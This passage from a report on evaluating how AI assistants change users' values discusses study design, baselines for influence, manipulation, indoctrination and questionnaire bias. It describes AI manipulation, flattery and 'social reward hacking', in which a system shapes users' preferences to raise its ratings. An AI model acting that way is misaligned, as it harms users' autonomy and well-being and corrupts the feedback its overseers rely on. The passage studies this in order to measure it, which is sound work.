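Montero-Marin and colleagues also asked whether more or better delivery went with better results. They used a technique that relies on the random assignment rather than on comparing keen pupils with reluctant ones. Roughly, it divides the difference in outcomes between the two groups of schools by the average amount of delivery. No aspect of delivery was significantly related to outcomes after a year, but this method cannot rule out delivery as the problem. The estimates for the depression score were 0.12 points for each step in teaching quality, 0.40 for each step of home practice during the course and 0.56 for each step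 of practice afterwards. Multiplied by the average levels of 3.8, 1.16 and 0.83, each comes to about 0.46 points, so the three results are the same small difference between the groups expressed in different units. To find out what regular practice would do, researchers would have to randomly assign some pupils to more of it, or to stronger encouragement to do it.

Even when a program is delivered and measured well, an average effect of zero can combine gains for some pupils with losses for others. Pupils already at high risk of mental health problems scored 1.47 points worse on depression (about 0.12 SD) after the mindfulness lessons than similar pupils in the control schools. Montero-Marin and colleagues therefore advise against giving the course to everyone. They also note that they ran many tests and found no more significant results than chance would produce, so the harm needs to be confirmed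 in new data.

Suppose a company designs an AI tutor to get pupils to check answers before accepting them. After a year, pupils who used it and pupils who used the ordinary version give the same answers to a questionnaire about checking. The company's logs might show that the tutor suggested checking in only three per cent of sessions, because most pupils wanted quick help with homework. The trial would then have hardly tested the idea. If the tutor did suggest checking in most sessions, the evaluators can plant a few errors in later exercises, in different subjects and without warning, much as Hartshorne and May planted dimes. If pupils who used the new version catch more of the errors, the questionnaire missed a real change. If both groups catch the same share, and there were enough pupils and errors to detect a useful difference, the tutor probably did not teach them to check.

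## Deciding which change to look for and what would count as harm or benefit

The company in that example could choose its outcome easily, because hardly anyone thinks checking answers is bad. A general assistant might change hundreds of attitudes, and people will disagree about which changes are welcome.

Before collecting any data, evaluators should write down which change they are looking for and whether they would count it as a harm or a benefit. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰) even when the assistant has no effect. They should also decide in advance what counts as harm or benefit because people can describe almost any change in values favourably or unfavourably once they have seen it. For example, if pupils defer less to their teachers after a year with an AI tutor,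 its makers can describe as independence what its critics would call rudeness.

Tests of knowledge rarely raise this second problem. The solution of 3x + 5 = 20 stays the same all year, so it is an improvement if more pupils find it. No such answer key exists for how much a person should value ambition or loyalty, and the data can't supply one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob now never wants to see them, but if the system converts him, he will want to see them all the time. Most people side with the original Bob. But the same mathematics could describe a man who hates exercise until someone gets him to take it up, and in that case the influence can look desirable.

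Facts provide part of the standard for judging whether a change is a harm or a benefit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that a system should at least not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. If a pupil loses interest in mathematics because her tutor has left her believing that nurses never use it, evaluators can call that a harm without deciding how much anyone should like mathematics.

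### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What to compare with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | Users become more favourable to nuclear power | Mean rating |
| Convergence | Users who disagreed about how strict parents should be now give similar answers | SD |
| Polarisation | Users who were mildly for or against a new road become strongly so | SD, and the share of answers near each end of the scale |
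| Change in certainty | A user still opposes the death penalty, but is now 95 per cent sure instead of 60 | Rated confidence |
| Change in priority among values | Honesty and success both still matter to a user, but success now comes first when they conflict | Importance of each value relative to the others |
| Change in the disposition to think for oneself | A user asks for a verdict before forming a view of her own | What users do when they could ask |
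| Preference for an AI over a person | A user takes a quarrel with a friend to the assistant and no longer to her sister | Whom users turn to, and how often |

An evaluator who looks only at averages will miss several of these. Suppose five users rate a policy 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a month later rate it 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 both times. But four of the five have changed their answers, and the SD has fallen by more than half:

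$$\sqrt{\frac{4+1+0+1+4}{4}} = 1.58 \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1+0+0+0+1}{4}} = 0.71$$

If the second set of answers had been 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the mean would still have been 3, but the SD would have risen to 2. Measuring a change in spread requires a control group just as much as measuring a change in the mean does. Users who answer more carefully the second time make fewer random errors, which narrows the spread even if nobody has changed their mind.

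The mean can also move without convergence. If everyone's rating rises by one point, users remain as far apart as before. Rahman and colleagues tested for both a shift in the mean and convergence, and found that participants' priorities moved in a common direction but did not become detectably more alike.

For the last two rows of the table, even whether a change is harmful or beneficial depends on details. Mitchell and colleagues list letting an AI form one's beliefs among the long-term risks, but a user who asks an assistant about drug interactions before forming a view is being sensible. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that an AI companion may relieve loneliness or draw people away from human company. An evaluator who counts only conversations with the AI can't tell which happened, and needs to know whether users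 talked with other people more or less.

### One pupil, before and after

Suppose Ines, a 17-year-old, talks to an AI careers assistant several times a week for a year. Her parents own a pharmacy in a small town and hope she will take it over. At the start, she puts duty to her family above independence. By the end, she puts independence first, plans to study design in a distant city and is glad of the change. The assistant never tells her anything false or recommends a choice, but it often asks what she wants and seldom asks what her parents need.

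Ines has changed for the worse if we judge her by the values she started with. This standard is attractive because a system seems to gain nothing by changing people if it is judged by their original values. But most education would fail it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built to satisfy the preferences that a user, Charlie, had at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot would keep encouraging them. The standard also doesn't reliably prevent change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet, and he then finds that he hates the life.

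A better baseline is the one that a control group estimates, the values Ines would have had by now without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from this baseline in the paths a person's preferences might take:

$$P(\text{path of preferences} \mid \text{AI}) \neq P(\text{path of preferences} \mid \text{no AI})$$

The definition identifies influence but not whether it is bad. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move people from a baseline, which in education might be what a human tutor would have done. They measure the distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. If evaluators applied this measure to group averages, the convergence from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 would count as no influence because both sets average 3. They would have to limit changes in spread separately.

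Kanwal and Tran also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. If Ines had put her family first because everyone told her that girls don't leave home, leaving her values unchanged would not have been neutral.

Ines has thought about the change and is glad of it, but her approval is hard to treat as decisive because the influence helped make her the person who now judges it. The same difficulty applies to one of Kanwal and Tran's standards, reflective endorsement, which requires that the person approve of the path she took when she looks back from the end of it. Bob the conspiracy theorist also approves of how he changed. In Carroll and colleagues' example, his first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up these scores breaks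 even after two exposures and is ahead after three. If only his final preferences count, converting him comes out ahead from the first exposure.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious standard permits an AI to do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. The earlier Ines might well object, in which case her assistant would fail. In many cases, only a system that does nothing passes.

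Evaluators can still make endorsement a more demanding test by waiting until Ines has gone some months without the assistant, showing her how unevenly its questions were distributed, and asking again. *Who's in Charge?* lists signs in conversation records that distinguish distorted values from developed ones, such as a user adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and later rejecting it, or resenting having left a moral judgement to the AI. Asking more than once also helps evaluators recognise when apparent changes in moral preference are only inconsistent answers, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns some are.

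### Reasons and manipulation

Evaluators could instead ignore where Ines ended up and look at how she got there. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws Simon's line between persuasion and manipulation slightly differently. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as giving people facts and sound reasons. They define manipulation as exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts, as well as deceiving them, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. They call this damage a process harm, and it occurs even if the decision turns out well. An outcome harm is a bad result, which rational persuasion can also cause. For example, an assistant might give excellent reasons to eat more healthily to someone who then develops an eating disorder.

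There is a good case for measuring only the process. People who disagree about whether Ines should run the pharmacy can agree that nobody should frighten or deceive her into either choice. Evaluators can score transcripts without following users for years or separating the assistant's effect from other influences. Outcomes also depend on the person, since counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulation makes it harder to choose well, so reducing it should also lead to fewer bad outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues make these arguments, but they want work on process to complement work on outcomes.

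They also admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach who cites good research on exercise and shames a client about her body is doing both at once. Ines's assistant would pass a check for lies, threats and flattery, but asking mostly about her own wishes might be a form of cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues include among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. To decide whether it is, someone would have to define a balanced set of questions, which means deciding how much weight her parents' needs deserve.

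Some influence also can't be seen in any single transcript. Kirk and colleagues use the term social reward hacking for cases where an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that raise the system's short-term scores, such as ratings or time spent, at the expense of the user's well-being. If pupils like Ines rate replies more highly when they praise the pupils' independence, training on those ratings could produce more such praise without anyone intending it. Each compliment might be harmless on its own, so evaluators would have to count them over the whole year.

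### The argument about indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long tried to draw a similar line between teaching and indoctrination. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) sorts their theories by whether they define indoctrination by what teachers teach, how they teach it or the state of mind that results. All three kinds have counterexamples. If teaching an ideology is indoctrination, ordinary lessons in favour of democracy are too. If indoctrination means bypassing pupils' reason, a school that drills pupils in arguments for God's existence and replies to every objection doesn't seem to indoctrinate them, though many people would say it does. If it means producing dogmatism, it includes teaching that leaves pupils unwilling to take climate change denial seriously, which many people would see nothing wrong with.

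Some philosophers define indoctrination by the teacher's intentions. John White, for example, holds that an indoctrinator must be trying to prevent reflection. Hand (2018) replies in *Moral education and indoctrination* that teaching indoctrinates if it leaves pupils holding beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument, whatever the teacher intended. Hand's definition suits AI systems better, because evaluators can test users' beliefs more easily than they can establish what, if anything, an assistant intends.

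Hand also gives evaluators a little more guidance on which changes count as harmful. Where reasonable people disagree, no argument is decisive, so a teacher who tries to make pupils believe one side must use some kind of pressure. Teachers should therefore present such questions without steering. But Hand argues that some moral standards are not open to reasonable disagreement. People are roughly equal in strength, care more about their own families than about strangers, and compete for scarce goods, so any society will tend towards conflict unless its members accept rules against killing, stealing, lying and cheating, and in favour of fairness, keeping promises and helping people in need. Teachers may teach these rules as justified, a position Hand develops at length in *A Theory of Moral Education*. On this view, an assistant that made its users more willing to cheat would be harmful, but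 an assistant should not steer Ines in her choice between family and independence, because that choice is open to reasonable disagreement.

Critics have attacked both halves of the position. White objects that a pupil can accept that society would collapse without a rule against theft and still see no reason not to steal sweets from a shop. Hand answers that he means the argument to justify a settled commitment to the rule, not to talk a child out of each theft. Clayton and Stevens call reasonable disagreement a red herring, and argue that Hand's theory of morality and the ban on indoctrination are in tension. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating, but warns that they will sometimes mistake a contested standard for a settled one. A company that trains one assistant for users in a hundred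 countries seems especially likely to make that mistake.

Siegel's *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (2009) comes closest to something evaluators can measure, because it describes indoctrinated people as holding their beliefs without proper regard to evidence. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena instead emphasize closed-mindedness that comes from emotional attachment to a belief. On both accounts, indoctrination comes in degrees and can fade, so researchers can measure it before and after a year with an assistant. Siegel adds that a person can be open-minded and still reason badly. To find out whether Ines thinks for herself, evaluators should therefore offer her a strong argument against her plan and, on another occasion, a weak one. A closed-minded pupil would resist both arguments and a gullible one would accept both, but if Ines weighs reasons well, the strong argument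 should shake her confidence more than the weak one.

Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any criterion of this sort can avoid judging content. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pavel describes a teacher in Idaho who was reprimanded for a classroom sign that read "Everyone is welcome here". Bare walls would have influenced the pupils too. Children can't rationally assess everything that forms their minds, because their schooling is still building that ability. Pavel also suspects that closed-minded devotion to personal autonomy would attract less suspicion than the same devotion to a religion. For example, many evaluators would see the constant questions Ines's assistant asked about what she wanted as respect for her judgement, not as lessons in individualism.

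Process checks still have some use despite Pavel's objection, because evaluators can detect lies and threats without deciding how Ines should live. But to certify an assistant as neutral, they must judge which considerations it ought to have raised.

### Parents, governments and whole populations

Parents and governments have some claim to make those judgements. Parents are responsible for their children, and voters can remove a government but not a software company. The change in Ines is a harm by her parents' standard, but few people would give them a veto if she were 27. Her government might count the same change as a success if it wanted young people to move to cities where employers need them. Governments can also have bad aims. The Chinese textbook reform succeeded by its sponsors' standard when students came to trust officials more. Evaluators can ask parents and officials what they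 want and test whether an assistant serves those aims, but someone still has to decide whether the aims are good.

None of these standards deals well with the number of people an assistant influences. Suppose Ines's assistant is honest, she endorses her choice and her parents come to accept it. The assistant may still have moved a million other pupils in the same direction by the same fair process, much as Rahman and colleagues' chatbots all moved people the same way.

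Human teachers have leanings too, but their effects partly cancel out. If half of a country's teachers move their pupils 0.2 SD towards independence and the other half move theirs 0.2 SD towards family duty, the national average stays the same. If one assistant moves every pupil 0.2 SD towards independence, the average shifts by that amount. A share of pupils who put independence first would rise from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent, which is roughly 80,000 more pupils in every million. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models often give highly similar answers to open-ended questions, so competition between companies may do little to offset such a shift. For the same reason, a study that compares users of one assistant with users of another could miss an effect that both assistants have.

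Measuring only the process would therefore leave out an effect that matters to a society even if it harms no individual user. Evaluators need a separate standard for changes in how varied users' views are. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models narrow expression and thought towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and socially advantaged groups. Such convergence is a concern on questions where people reasonably disagree, but few people would regret it if everyone came to agree that vaccines don't cause autism or that slavery is wrong. Hand's distinction is useful here even to evaluators who would draw the line elsewhere.

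### A written outcome statement

Because these standards conflict, evaluators have to say which one their study uses and who chose it. The statement below is for a careers assistant like the one Ines used. On a contested question, any shift away from the comparison group can be harmful, so the statement covers shifts in both directions. A shift of 0.15 SD, the threshold, would raise the share of pupils who put independence first from 50 to about 56 per cent, or lower it to about 44.

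| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and users | A careers assistant that schools will offer to pupils aged 16 to 18 for one school year |
| Main outcome | The importance pupils give to their own independence relative to duty to their families |
| Comparison | Similar pupils who see a human careers adviser and do not have the assistant |
| Harm | A difference of 0.15 SD or more between the group averages, in either direction, or an SD at least 10 per cent smaller among pupils with the assistant |
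| Benefit | None on the main outcome, because people reasonably disagree about the right balance |
| Governing standard | The spread of views among pupils as a whole. A panel of pupils, parents and teachers chose it before the study began |
| Second outcome | How much more a strong argument against their plans moves pupils than a weak one does. A larger gap than in the comparison group is a benefit, and a smaller one is a harm |
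| Process check | False statements, threats and flattery, and the number of questions about the pupil's own wishes for each question about other people's needs |
| Endorsement | Three months after losing access, pupils see a summary of what the assistant asked them and say whether they welcome any change in their priorities |
| Evidence that does not count | Satisfaction ratings, time spent with the assistant and the careers pupils choose |
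| If the results conflict | Harm on the main outcome stands even if the process check finds nothing wrong and pupils welcome the change. The schools then withdraw the assistant until its makers have rebalanced its questions and a new study has tested it |

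## Choosing a measure and checking that it measures values

The outcome statement for the careers assistant sets a threshold of 0.15 SD for a change in how pupils weigh their own independence against duty to their families. Evaluators still have to decide how to measure that change. They could ask the pupils or their parents, observe what pupils do when the two values conflict, or look for signs of either value in the pupils' essays. These methods may give different results, and a questionnaire can show a fall in a value that rose.

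### Six kinds of measure

Duckworth and Yeager (2015), in *Measurement Matters*, compare three ways of measuring qualities such as self-control: pupil questionnaires, teacher questionnaires, and performance tasks. They find flaws in all three and argue that the best choice depends on what the score is for. Their approach extends easily to other measures used in studies of AI.

| Measure | What it catches | How it fails |
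|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | What a person thinks, feels and considers important, over many occasions | She may misread an item, give the approved answer or judge herself by an unusual standard |
| Report by a teacher or parent | Conduct that other people see over weeks or months | Raters see only part of her life, and their general impression of her colours every answer |
| Behavioural task | What she does in a fixed situation | The situation is artificial, practice and unrelated skills affect the result, and one task predicts another poorly |
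| Choice with real money or effort | What she will give up for something she says she values | The same sum costs a poor person more, and small stakes may not engage the value |
| Moral dilemma | Which consideration wins when two conflict | Different values can lead to the same verdict, and details of the story can sway it |
| Score computed from text | Signs of a quality in what she writes anyway | The score may reflect her topic, her fluency or words she has borrowed from an AI |

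Self-report has a unique advantage for measuring values. *Do Students with Varying Academic Ability Benefit Equally from Personal Qualities?* agrees with Duckworth and Yeager that questionnaires are arguably the best measure of internal psychological states, because respondents can draw on many observations of their own thoughts and feelings. Only Ines can observe how much she cares about independence. Her parents can report whether she still helps in the pharmacy, but she may help out of duty, affection or a need for money.

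A news report on the essay, Blad (2015), in *Researchers*, gives several of Duckworth and Yeager's examples. A teacher who has decided that Sally is a "good kid" may credit her with self-control she has never shown. In a trial of an AI tutor, a teacher who likes the product could similarly overrate every pupil who uses it, so raters should not know which pupils those are. Tasks have a different problem. If a child leaves some toys alone because an adult told her to, she may be controlling herself or just obeying. In the marshmallow test, where children can eat a few marshmallows now or wait for more, researchers watch a child resist sweets placed in front of her, but at home a sensible child would cover them with a cloth or leave the room.

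Some choices reveal little because the person choosing gives up nothing. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used nine questions in which people chose among three ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. Giving away points costs nothing unless someone converts them into money. Evaluators can instead pay participants £5 and invite them to give some of it away, or record how much effort participants put into a task. Zamarro, Nichols and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of survey effort measures of grit and self-control*, treat the survey itself as such a task, since filling in a questionnaire in class feels like schoolwork. Careless answers are then evidence about self-control, although they might also come from a pupil who reads slowly or thinks the survey is silly.

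Rahman and colleagues wanted dilemmas in which either choice is defensible, as in Kohlberg's interview. They shortlisted 30 from real requests for advice online and kept three. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where a partner wants to live. A recommendation to take the job could reflect either ambition or concern for the couple's finances. Rahman and colleagues measured values with a separate questionnaire and did not score which option people recommended.

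Software can also estimate a person's values from her writing, without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation such scores are only weak approximations, tied to the context they were developed in. In studies of AI, participants may also pick up the chatbot's wording. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's written advice with the messages from her own chatbot, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of her content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for her own conversation than for the other person's. A program that scored this advice for values would therefore partly be scoring the chatbot's prose. If Ines's assistant often writes about "your own path" and she picks up the phrase, she will look more independent whether or not her priorities have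 changed.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory is the usual starting point for measuring values directly. According to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, it began in 1992 with ten values, grew to nineteen in 2012 and has support from studies in more than 80 countries. The values form a circle. Neighbours, such as achievement and power, express compatible motives, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, as ambition for oneself often does with care for others. Schwartz also combines the nineteen into four broad groups:

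| Group | Values in it | Group on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through wealth, face (protecting one's public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
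| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to one, being dependable, concern for everyone's welfare, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Face and humility lie on the borders between groups, and some researchers leave them out of the group scores.

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures all nineteen values with 57 short descriptions of a fictitious person, three for each value. One reads "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire is suitable from about age 11.

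Even this long list may not contain the outcome that evaluators want to measure. For Ines, independent action matches one side of the comparison well, but "duty to family" is not among the nineteen. It overlaps with tradition and not upsetting others, which belong to conservation, and with being dependable, which belongs to self-transcendence. The conservation score would also include her views on national security. Evaluators would do better to choose the relevant descriptions before the study, or to write and test new ones about family duty.

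With only three descriptions per value, reliabilities in *An Empirical Comparison*, here a measure of how well the answers to related items agree, ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for protecting nature. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* reports 0.81 to 0.90 for the four broad groups. Random error shrinks effect sizes, so a true shift of 0.15 SD would appear as about 0.12 SD on a scale as unreliable as the one for humility, and as 0.14 SD on the score for openness to change. A small study therefore has a better chance of detecting a change in the broad groups.

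### Centring the scores

Some people give high ratings to everything. To recover their priorities, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's mean rating across all the items from her rating of each value:

$$\text{priority} = \text{rating of the value} - \text{mean of all her ratings}$$

A pupil's ratings can rise without any change in her priorities. Suppose her rating of achievement rises from 4 to 5, her rating of benevolence from 5 to 6, and her mean rating from 4.5 to 5.5. Achievement is 0.5 below her mean both times, and benevolence is 0.5 above it. She may care more about everything, or she may be using the scale more generously.

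Centring makes a pupil's scores across all values add up to zero, so when one rises, others must fall. A pupil who rates four values at 4 and then raises achievement alone to 6 has a new mean of 4.5. The centred scores of the other three values drop from 0 to −0.5, although she rates them as before.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' centred scores for self-transcendence fell after the chatbot conversations, mostly because participants cared more about other things, chiefly achievement and power. Their raw self-transcendence ratings fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, while their mean rating of all the values rose by 0.07 to 0.26. The centred scores alone could suggest that AI had made them care less about other people. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers criticise centring, and repeats its tests with raw scores. AI studies should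 do the same, because centred scores show which values have become more important relative to others, while raw scores show whether people have rated any value lower.

### When people judge themselves by different standards

West, Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *Promise and Paradox*, gave questionnaires on self-control, grit and conscientiousness to 1,368 eighth-graders (aged about 14) in 32 Boston schools. Grit means sustained interest and effort towards long-term goals, and conscientiousness means being organised, responsible and hard-working. Five of the schools were oversubscribed charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local school district. Some charter schools in Boston follow a "no excuses" approach, with firm discipline and an explicit aim of building character.

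The questionnaire answers were related to pupils' behaviour. In Education Next's *The Limitations of Self-Report Measures of Non-Cognitive Skills*, West reports that pupils in the bottom quarter for self-control missed 2.9 more days of school than those in the top quarter and were nearly three times as likely to have been suspended. Yet pupils at the charter schools, whose test scores had risen much more, rated their self-control 0.23 SD lower than pupils at ordinary schools did.

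Families who choose charter schools differ from those who don't, so West and colleagues used the lotteries that decide who gets a place. Among 200 applicants, they estimated that each year at a charter school lowered self-rated self-control by 0.21 SD and grit by 0.12 SD. Each year also cut absences by 1.4 days and probably raised mathematics scores by about 0.11 SD.

West and colleagues think reference bias is a more likely explanation than weaker self-control, because pupils at a demanding school may come to expect more of themselves. Charter pupils did rate their schools' expectations 0.57 points higher on a five-point scale. Weaker self-control would also be hard to reconcile with these schools' better attendance, and other studies of similar schools found more homework, more college enrolment and fewer teenage pregnancies without any rise in self-rated perseverance. But West and colleagues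 call their evidence circumstantial, and the lottery's winners and losers in their small sample were not perfectly matched at the start.

*Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence from 229,685 adolescents in three groups.

Their largest study covered 206,589 final-year pupils at 562 Mexican high schools, who rated their own grit in 2012 or 2013. Comparing the two year groups within each school removed lasting differences between schools, such as their neighbourhoods. Pupils with better marks rated themselves higher, by 0.43 SD for each SD in marks. But among pupils with equal marks, those in a year group with better marks rated themselves lower, with a coefficient of −0.25. When Lira and colleagues used test scores instead of marks, the year-group coefficients were smaller,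 at −0.09 for mathematics and −0.07 for reading.

If pupils set their standards by watching others, only the classmates they see should matter. In the second study, of 21,818 pupils in 62 American schools, Lira and colleagues used timetables to separate each pupil's classmates, who shared an academic class with the pupil, from other schoolmates. Pupils rated their own conscientiousness slightly lower when their classmates had higher marks (−0.06), but the ratings were unrelated to the marks of other schoolmates (0.01). Pupils also guessed how many hours another pupil meant by "a lot of homework". Their guesses were higher when their classmates had higher marks (0.23), but not when other schoolmates did (−0.03).

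High-achieving classmates might still make pupils less diligent, for example by discouraging them. The third study therefore included a task in which pupils don't rate themselves. In the Academic Diligence Task, pupils have three blocks of three minutes in which they can switch freely between single-digit subtraction and playing Tetris or watching videos. The score is the number of correct answers. The problems are so easy that the typical pupil got 98 per cent of her attempts right, so the score mostly reflects how long she kept working. Of 1,278 final-year pupils at 15 charter schools, 802 did the task. Six years after high school, Lira and colleagues checked who had graduated from college. In the table, a figure above 1 means that pupils with higher scores had better odds of graduating.

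| Measure in high school | Comparing pupils in the same school | Comparing schools |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated self-control | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Self-rated grit | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Academic Diligence Task | 1.17 | 1.58 |

Within a school, all three measures predicted graduation about equally well. Between schools, higher questionnaire scores went with lower graduation rates, which was not true of task scores. There were only fifteen schools, and pupils were not randomly assigned to classmates. Lira and colleagues also never measured standards and behaviour in the same pupils, so they could not observe the two diverging. Still, the three studies have different weaknesses and their results agree, which makes reference bias the best available explanation.

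The bias is also about as large as the threshold for harm from the careers assistant, 0.15 SD. Lira and colleagues estimate that having peers one SD above average lowers a pupil's self-rating by 0.1 to 0.2 SD.

### How a tutor could change the standard

An AI tutor may influence standards as classmates do, because it comments on a pupil's work every day. Take a pupil who studies for one hour a night and calls that "a lot". Her tutor describes how successful students work, and after a year she studies for 1.5 hours but reserves "a lot" for two. If her self-rating depends roughly on the ratio of the two, then

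$$\frac{1}{1} = 1 \quad\text{before}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{2} = 0.75 \quad\text{after}$$

She studies half as much again, and her self-rating has fallen by a quarter.

A randomised trial would not correct this. Random assignment makes the two groups' standards alike on average at the start, but a year with the tutor can then change the standards of one group only. If a similar pupil in the control group still studies for one hour and calls it a lot, her ratio stays at 1, and the trial shows a harmful effect of −0.25 from a tutor that added half an hour of study a night. The same paradox appeared in the Boston lotteries, which assigned school places at random.

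Flattery could produce the opposite error. If the tutor praises an hour of study as exceptional until the pupil thinks 45 minutes is a lot, the ratio rises to 1.33 even though the pupil studies no more than before. A company that evaluated its tutor by questionnaire alone would mistake the effect of the praise for greater diligence.

Values may be less vulnerable than dispositions. In the Boston study, belief in a growth mindset showed no such paradox. West and colleagues suggest that pupils can report a private belief without comparing themselves with anyone, whereas "I am a hard worker" prompts comparison. By the same reasoning, "independence is important to me" should be safer than "I am an independent person", though a year of conversations about independence could still change what Ines thinks the word means.

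### Approved answers and the effect of being asked

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If it raises everyone's score equally, it doesn't affect the difference between two groups. But an AI tutor may teach one group which answers sound good, as a single lesson in the approved answers seems to have done in Detroit, and that would distort the comparison.

Small changes in how researchers give a questionnaire can also affect the answers. *Sensitivity of Self-reported Noncognitive Skills to Survey Administration Conditions* describes two experiments in which pupils rated their own noncognitive skills. In one, researchers told some pupils about the importance of these skills before the pupils rated themselves. In the other, researchers offered rewards for performance on a separate task. The results of both suggest that the conditions affected pupils' self-ratings.

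Someone other than the tutor should therefore ask the questions, in the same setting for both groups, and pupils should know that neither the tutor nor their teachers will see the answers. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and revealed only at the end that they were studying values. Evaluators can also copy the Detroit committee and ask a separate group to give the most approved answers. If that group's scores rise sharply, the questionnaire is easy to fake, and a rise among the tutor's users is weak evidence that their values changed.

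Answering questions about values can itself change people's priorities, by leading them to think about things they had taken for granted. In Rahman and colleagues' control group, priorities moved about a third as far as in the chatbot groups, in a different direction, though the fixed text this group read may explain part of this. A control group removes the effect of being asked only if that effect is the same in both groups. It may differ, because a pupil who has just answered questions about independence may raise the subject with her assistant. To find out, researchers can randomly choose some participants in each group to answer only at the end. If the assistant's effect is about the same with and without the first questionnaire, that questionnaire did little to change it.

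### Whether a scale works alike across groups and times

A comparison of averages assumes that people with the same values give the same answers, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. Statisticians call this measurement invariance, and test it with a model of each item:

$$\text{answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{value} + \text{error}$$

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and τ is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the value's scale. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same items go together in each group. If λ is also equal across groups, researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as age. To compare averages, they need τ to be equal too.

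Suppose a tutor often uses "independent" to mean working without hints. Its users might then rate their agreement with one of the three items on independence 0.3 points higher, even though they value independence no more than before. Their average on the three items would rise by 0.1 points, which is a false effect of about 0.13 SD if the SD is 0.8.

Failures of this kind are common in research across countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which the European Social Survey uses. Researchers had to merge neighbouring values until only seven remained. For those seven, the factor loadings (λ) were equal across countries but the intercepts (τ) were not, so differences between the countries' averages may mean little. Studies of an assistant's effects in several countries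 should therefore compare the changes within each country, not the final scores.

A scale can pass an invariance test even though users' standards have changed. The test can detect a shift in one item out of three, because that item no longer fits with the others. But if a tutor raises τ by the same amount on every item, the data look exactly as they would if the value itself had risen.

### Remedies and their limits

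Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictitious people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The pupil in the study-time example might read about Amira, who studies for one hour a night, and Ben, who studies for two:

| | Amira (1 hour) | Ben (2 hours) | Herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4 | 5 | 4 (studies 1 hour) |
| June | 2 | 4 | 3 (studies 1.5 hours) |

Her rating of herself fell from 4 to 3, but she rose relative to the fixed examples, from level with Amira in September to halfway between Amira and Ben in June. West and colleagues report that Kyllonen and Bertling used this method on an international survey of pupils and reversed several paradoxical correlations between countries. But vignettes take time and demand careful reading, and Lira and colleagues note that they do not always work as intended. The method also relies on people judging characters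 in a story as they judge themselves. A tutor's personal praise, for example, may change how a pupil sees her own hour of study without changing how she sees Amira's.

In a retrospective pretest, people who have finished a programme rate themselves as they are now and as they think they were at the start. This deals with response shift, in which people come to understand the same question differently. Lira and colleagues describe a study of interview-skills training in which trainees rated their earlier selves lower in retrospect than they had at the time. Independent judges of their performance agreed better with the change measured from the retrospective ratings than with the ordinary before-and-after difference. But memory is unreliable, and people who have put effort into a programme like to think they have improved. A tutor that keeps telling pupils how much they have improved could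 lower their ratings of their past selves without changing their ratings of their present selves.

More concrete questions help somewhat. Charter pupils did not report more self-control than other pupils, but they did report more minutes of homework. However, the Boston self-control scale was already based on how often pupils did specific things, such as losing focus in class, and it still produced the paradox. Pupils at a strict school may notice their lapses more.

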